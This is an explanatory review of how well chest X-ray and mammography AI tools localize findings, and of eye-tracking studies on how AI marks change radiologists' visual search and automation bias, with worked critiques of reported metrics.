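Accurate diagnosis does not guarantee accurate location, as Wollek's heat maps showed. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that judges each small patch of an X-ray separately and averages the results. It classified X-rays about as well as a standard network (AUC 0.907 versus 0.908), but the brightest point of its heat map fell on the finding in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for a common type of heat map from the standard network.

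Even a well-placed heat map may not reveal why the AI gave its answer. Wienholt and colleagues cite research in which a network detected pneumonia partly from the "L" and "R" markers that radiographers put on X-rays. If a heat map highlighted the diseased lung while the network relied on a marker, the clinician would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Models that draw boxes also have low average IoU scores. In *MedMO* (2026), the best model scored 16.4% on a public collection of chest X-rays. *CheXGround* (2026) reports that its score for locating abnormalities on other collections rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. If the box and the finding are the same size, a sideways shift of nearly half the box's width gives an IoU of 35.5%. Individual errors vary much more, because an average can combine accurate boxes with complete misses.

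Some average IoU scores leave out the AI's misses. When an image has several boxes, *RadSight* (2026) averages only pairs of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3. If the AI located one of three findings on an X-ray with an IoU of 0.6 and missed the other two, only the 0.6 would count toward the average.

### What 94.7% agreement includes

The main scores reported for the Thai program Inspectra CXR are much higher. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company that makes it, trained the program on X-rays labelled by disease but not by location. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, they compared its heat maps with areas that radiologists had marked on 4,549 abnormal X-rays.

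| Finding | Lesions located | Share of lesion covered | Share of heat map on lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy or dense shadowing | 89.2% | 44% | 62% |
| Mass | 84.4% | 63% | 57% |
| Nodule | 83.4% | 85% | 13% |
| Fluid around the lung | 80.3% | 67% | 40% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 66.4% | 55% | 37% |
| Pneumothorax | 63.6% | 42% | 32% |

The lesion localisation fraction, the average share of lesions located, was 77.9%. Chamveha and colleagues say they counted a lesion as located if the IoU was at least 0.5, but the nodule figures don't fit that rule. IoU can't be higher than the share of the heat map that lies on the lesion. If 83.4% of nodules had an IoU of at least 0.5, that share would average at least 42%, but it was 13%. The researchers may have used a looser rule for nodules, such as how much of the lesion the heat map covered.

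The nodule result is better for cropping than the 13% suggests. The heat map covered most of the nodule and averaged about six times its area. If both were square, the heat map would be about 2.5 times as wide as the nodule, so a crop around it would already include surrounding context. For a pneumothorax, the heat map covered less than half of the lesion, so a crop could cut off much of the lung edge that the clinician needs to see.

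Chamveha and colleagues also report 94.7% agreement with radiologists about location. They compared the heat maps with the marked areas and sorted the X-rays into four groups, so the figure is not the share of heat maps that radiologists approved while using the program.

| Result | X-rays | Counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map overlapped every lesion by more than 50% | 789 | Yes |
| Covered every lesion but also highlighted other areas | 2,767 | Yes |
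| Missed some lesions | 753 | Yes |
| Did not overlap any lesion | 240 | No |

Only 17% of the X-rays showed full agreement. Chamveha and colleagues also count X-rays with lesions the program missed as agreement, because the radiologist is adding to the program's findings instead of contradicting them. Without those X-rays, total agreement would fall from 94.7% to 78%. A clinician who saw only a crop of the highlighted area might never see the missed lesion.

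The comparison also didn't account for the type of lesion, so a correctly placed heat map counted as agreement even if the program named the wrong disease. Because every X-ray was abnormal, the 94.7% does not measure how often the program marks healthy patients' X-rays.

*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* had a more useful way to judge location. Two specialists compared each highlighted area with a CT scan and counted it as correct only if there was air around the lung at that spot.

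## Where readers look when AI marks are shown

When an AI box is in the wrong place, showing the full image keeps the missed disease on the screen, but this only helps a clinician who looks beyond the box. Researchers can test whether clinicians do so by using an eye tracker, a camera that records where on the screen a person looks.

Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tracked the eyes of six radiology residents and six expert chest and heart radiologists as they interpreted 50 frontal chest X-rays under three conditions: before AI, with AI and after AI (*The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, *Investigative Radiology*). In the AI condition, a program added marks and confidence scores.

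### Comparing gaze paths on a grid

Many radiologists go through a chest X-ray in a regular order so that they don't skip any part of it. To measure how regular the order was, Belde and colleagues divided each X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid and recorded the sequence of squares each reader looked at. If the grid covered a film 35 cm wide, each square would be 5 cm across, so a nodule and a vessel 2 cm away could fall in the same square.

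They compared the sequences by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. To allow for different lengths, researchers often divide this number by the length of the longer sequence, which gives a value between 0 (identical) and 1.

Suppose a reader usually looks down one lung through squares A, B and C, then down the other through D, E and F. The table compares that path with four others.

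| Path on another film | Sequence | Edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | ABCDEF | 0 | 0 |
| Looks at an AI mark in E, then searches as usual | EABCDEF | 1 | 0.14 |
| Stops after the first lung | ABC | 3 | 0.50 |
| Starts with the other lung | DEFABC | 6 | 1.00 |

A reader who ignores one lung gets a smaller distance than a reader who looks at both lungs in the opposite order. The measure therefore mainly reflects viewing order, and a large distance doesn't mean that the reader looked at less of the chest.

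### Residents changed their search and experts did not

The residents' gaze paths became much less regular with AI and remained less regular afterwards. The experts' paths did not change significantly. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI disrupted the residents' systematic search and may interfere with how trainees learn to read X-rays.

The change during AI use is less worrying than it sounds. Marks appear in different places on different films, so a resident who looked at each mark first and then searched the whole chest would have less regular paths than before. This doesn't explain the change after AI use as well, because the marks were gone, but that condition came last, and tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed. The experts' stable paths count somewhat against this, but residents may tire or adapt differently. A control group of residents who completed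 all three rounds of reading without AI would have shown whether the change occurs without it.

### Boxes and lung coverage

The three radiologists in *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* looked at more of the lungs when a box was on the image, which suggests that the marks did not narrow their search. The figures below are medians for films on which the box correctly marked a nodule or mass.

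| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area covered, no boxes | 68.0% | 46.8% | 62.4% |
| Lung area covered, boxes | 85.5% | 52.9% | 73.9% |
| Time to first look at the lesion, no boxes | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Time to first look at the lesion, boxes | 1.0 second | 1.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Reading time, no boxes | 10.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
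| Reading time, boxes | 14.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds |

When boxes were shown, the radiologists looked at the lesion sooner, but they spent longer on it and on the film as a whole. After adjusting for differences between readers and films, the researchers estimated that boxes added 4.9 seconds of reading time and increased lung coverage by 10.5 percentage points.

Some of that increase may have come from the order of the sessions. The radiologists always saw the boxes in the first session, and may have read faster in the second because they remembered some of the films. The coverage measure also counted every part of the lung within about one degree of the gaze path, including parts that the eye swept across without stopping. A radiologist who kept glancing between a box and the other lung would cover a lot of lung without inspecting much of it.

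Radiologist 2 covered slightly more lung with boxes than without, but was the reader who missed all 12 nodules when the box was somewhere else. The coverage figures come from different films, so they don't show whether the radiologist looked at those 12 nodules.

### Narrower search in mammography

The result was the opposite for breast X-rays. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reported on 12 radiologists who read 150 screening mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists immediately saw the AI's overall risk category for each mammogram and could click a button to see the AI's marks.

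| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time to first look at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

With AI marks available, the radiologists looked at less of the breast, spent more time on the cancers and were more accurate. These three differences were statistically significant. The radiologists did not reach the cancers significantly sooner, probably because the marks stayed hidden until they clicked.

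The marks may not have caused all of the narrowing. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that average reading time fell from 25.1 to 20.1 seconds on mammograms that the AI rated low risk, so the low-risk rating could also have shortened the search. The radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before displaying the marks and 4.7% afterwards, but they had already searched the image once before they displayed them. The session without AI also always took place at least 52 days before the session with AI.

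A narrower search is most dangerous when the AI has missed the disease, but this study provides little evidence about such cases because the AI rated none of the 75 cancers low risk. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many AI errors in their study, *Automation bias in action*. Ten British readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The AI was right on 32, missed cancer on 14 and wrongly marked another 14.

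With AI, the readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Their fixation rate changed far less, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to reduced search effort. That may be partly right, but the overall fixation rate doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancers they missed.

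On the mammograms with false marks, the readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it (specificity rose from 21% to 39%). This may have been because the AI marked regions scoring as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who was already suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

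Hiding the marks until the reader asks for them may not prevent missed cancers. In a later experiment described by Gommers, nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, including 48 on which the AI was wrong. On those 48, the radiologists' AUC was 0.383 without AI, 0.230 when they had to click to see the marks and 0.213 when the marks appeared immediately. Both AI displays were significantly worse than no AI but did not differ significantly from each other. The AUCs are below the chance level of 0.5 because the researchers selected cancers the AI rated as unsuspicious and healthy breasts it rated as suspicious, and these evidently misled the radiologists too. Both displays also showed the AI's risk category immediately, so the experiment did not test hiding all AI output until the reader had finished searching, as Hupse's system did for each location.

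These results may not carry over to chest X-rays. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast, and the reader looks for one disease. A chest X-ray can show many diseases on a single image, and the AI may not be designed to detect all of them. In breast screening, one suspicious area is enough to call a woman back for more tests, which may uncover a second cancer. A patient whose chest X-ray shows both a nodule and a pneumothorax may need urgent treatment for the pneumothorax, which a report of the nodule alone would not prompt.

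### Missing a second abnormality after finding the first

A radiologist who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another on the same image. This is called satisfaction of search, after a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied with the first finding and stop looking.

The evidence that readers miss further abnormalities because they stop searching early is mixed. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which radiologists spent as long on chest films with several abnormalities as on films with one. In another experiment, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Finding the first abnormality may use up attention or prepare the reader to see only similar ones. Stopping early may still contribute, because *Satisfaction of search* reports that it was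 associated with missed second targets in an artificial version of the task.

An AI mark can also hold a reader's attention even if the reader finds no abnormality, as Krupinski's circles seemed to do when they made tumours just outside them harder to detect. A correct mark could cause both problems because it draws attention to one place and helps the reader find a first abnormality there.

Researchers usually measure satisfaction of search by adding a simulated nodule to a film that already shows some other disease, then comparing how well readers detect that disease with and without the nodule. Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether computer marks would reduce the effect on chest X-rays. Even with marks that always pointed to the target and never to anything else, the size of the effect did not differ significantly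 from that in earlier experiments without marks (p = 0.52).

Readers also seemed more reluctant to report abnormalities when there were marks (p = 0.052). Berbaum and Caldwell thought this might mean that readers searched less for other disease. But Berbaum and Krupinski, in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, found that adding nodules made readers reluctant to report other abnormalities without shortening the time they spent on the film. The reluctance in the earlier experiment may therefore have had little to do with reduced search.

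The review by Adamo and colleagues reports that people searching simple displays of letters missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared after they had found it. Software might help clinicians in a similar way by hiding an AI mark once they have made a decision about it. The benefit might be smaller on an X-ray, because the abnormality would still be visible.

### Looking at a region without recognising disease

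If eye tracking shows that a reader never looked directly at a missed nodule, a failed search is a likely reason for the miss. Eye tracking is much less informative when the reader did look at the nodule. The counts below are approximate, calculated from Gommers's percentages for the 2025 mammography study. In each condition, the radiologists had 900 chances to detect a cancer.

| Missed cancers | Without AI | With AI |
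|---|---|---|
| Never looked at | 21 | 10 |
| Looked at for one second or less | 50 | 24 |
| Looked at for more than one second | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

Although the radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI, they did not overlook more cancers. Of the cancers they missed with AI, they had looked at about 70% for more than a second but still decided that the woman did not need further tests.

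The one-second cut-off is as rough a guide as Kundel and Nodine's 600 milliseconds, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to describe their search aloud and found that fewer misses were conscious decisions than viewing time had suggested. The radiologists also missed fewer second abnormalities, perhaps because talking made them search more deliberately. A display that prompted clinicians to record what they saw in a marked region might have a similar effect, but Berbaum's experiment did not involve AI marks.

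A change in gaze isn't a reliable sign of better accuracy either. With correct boxes, the three chest radiologists looked at more of the lungs and detected more lesions. The Dutch radiologists looked at less of the breast and also became more accurate. Taib's readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them, although their fixation rate barely changed. The irregular gaze paths of Belde's residents could therefore have accompanied better or worse detection, and finding out which would require counting the abnormalities they found and missed.
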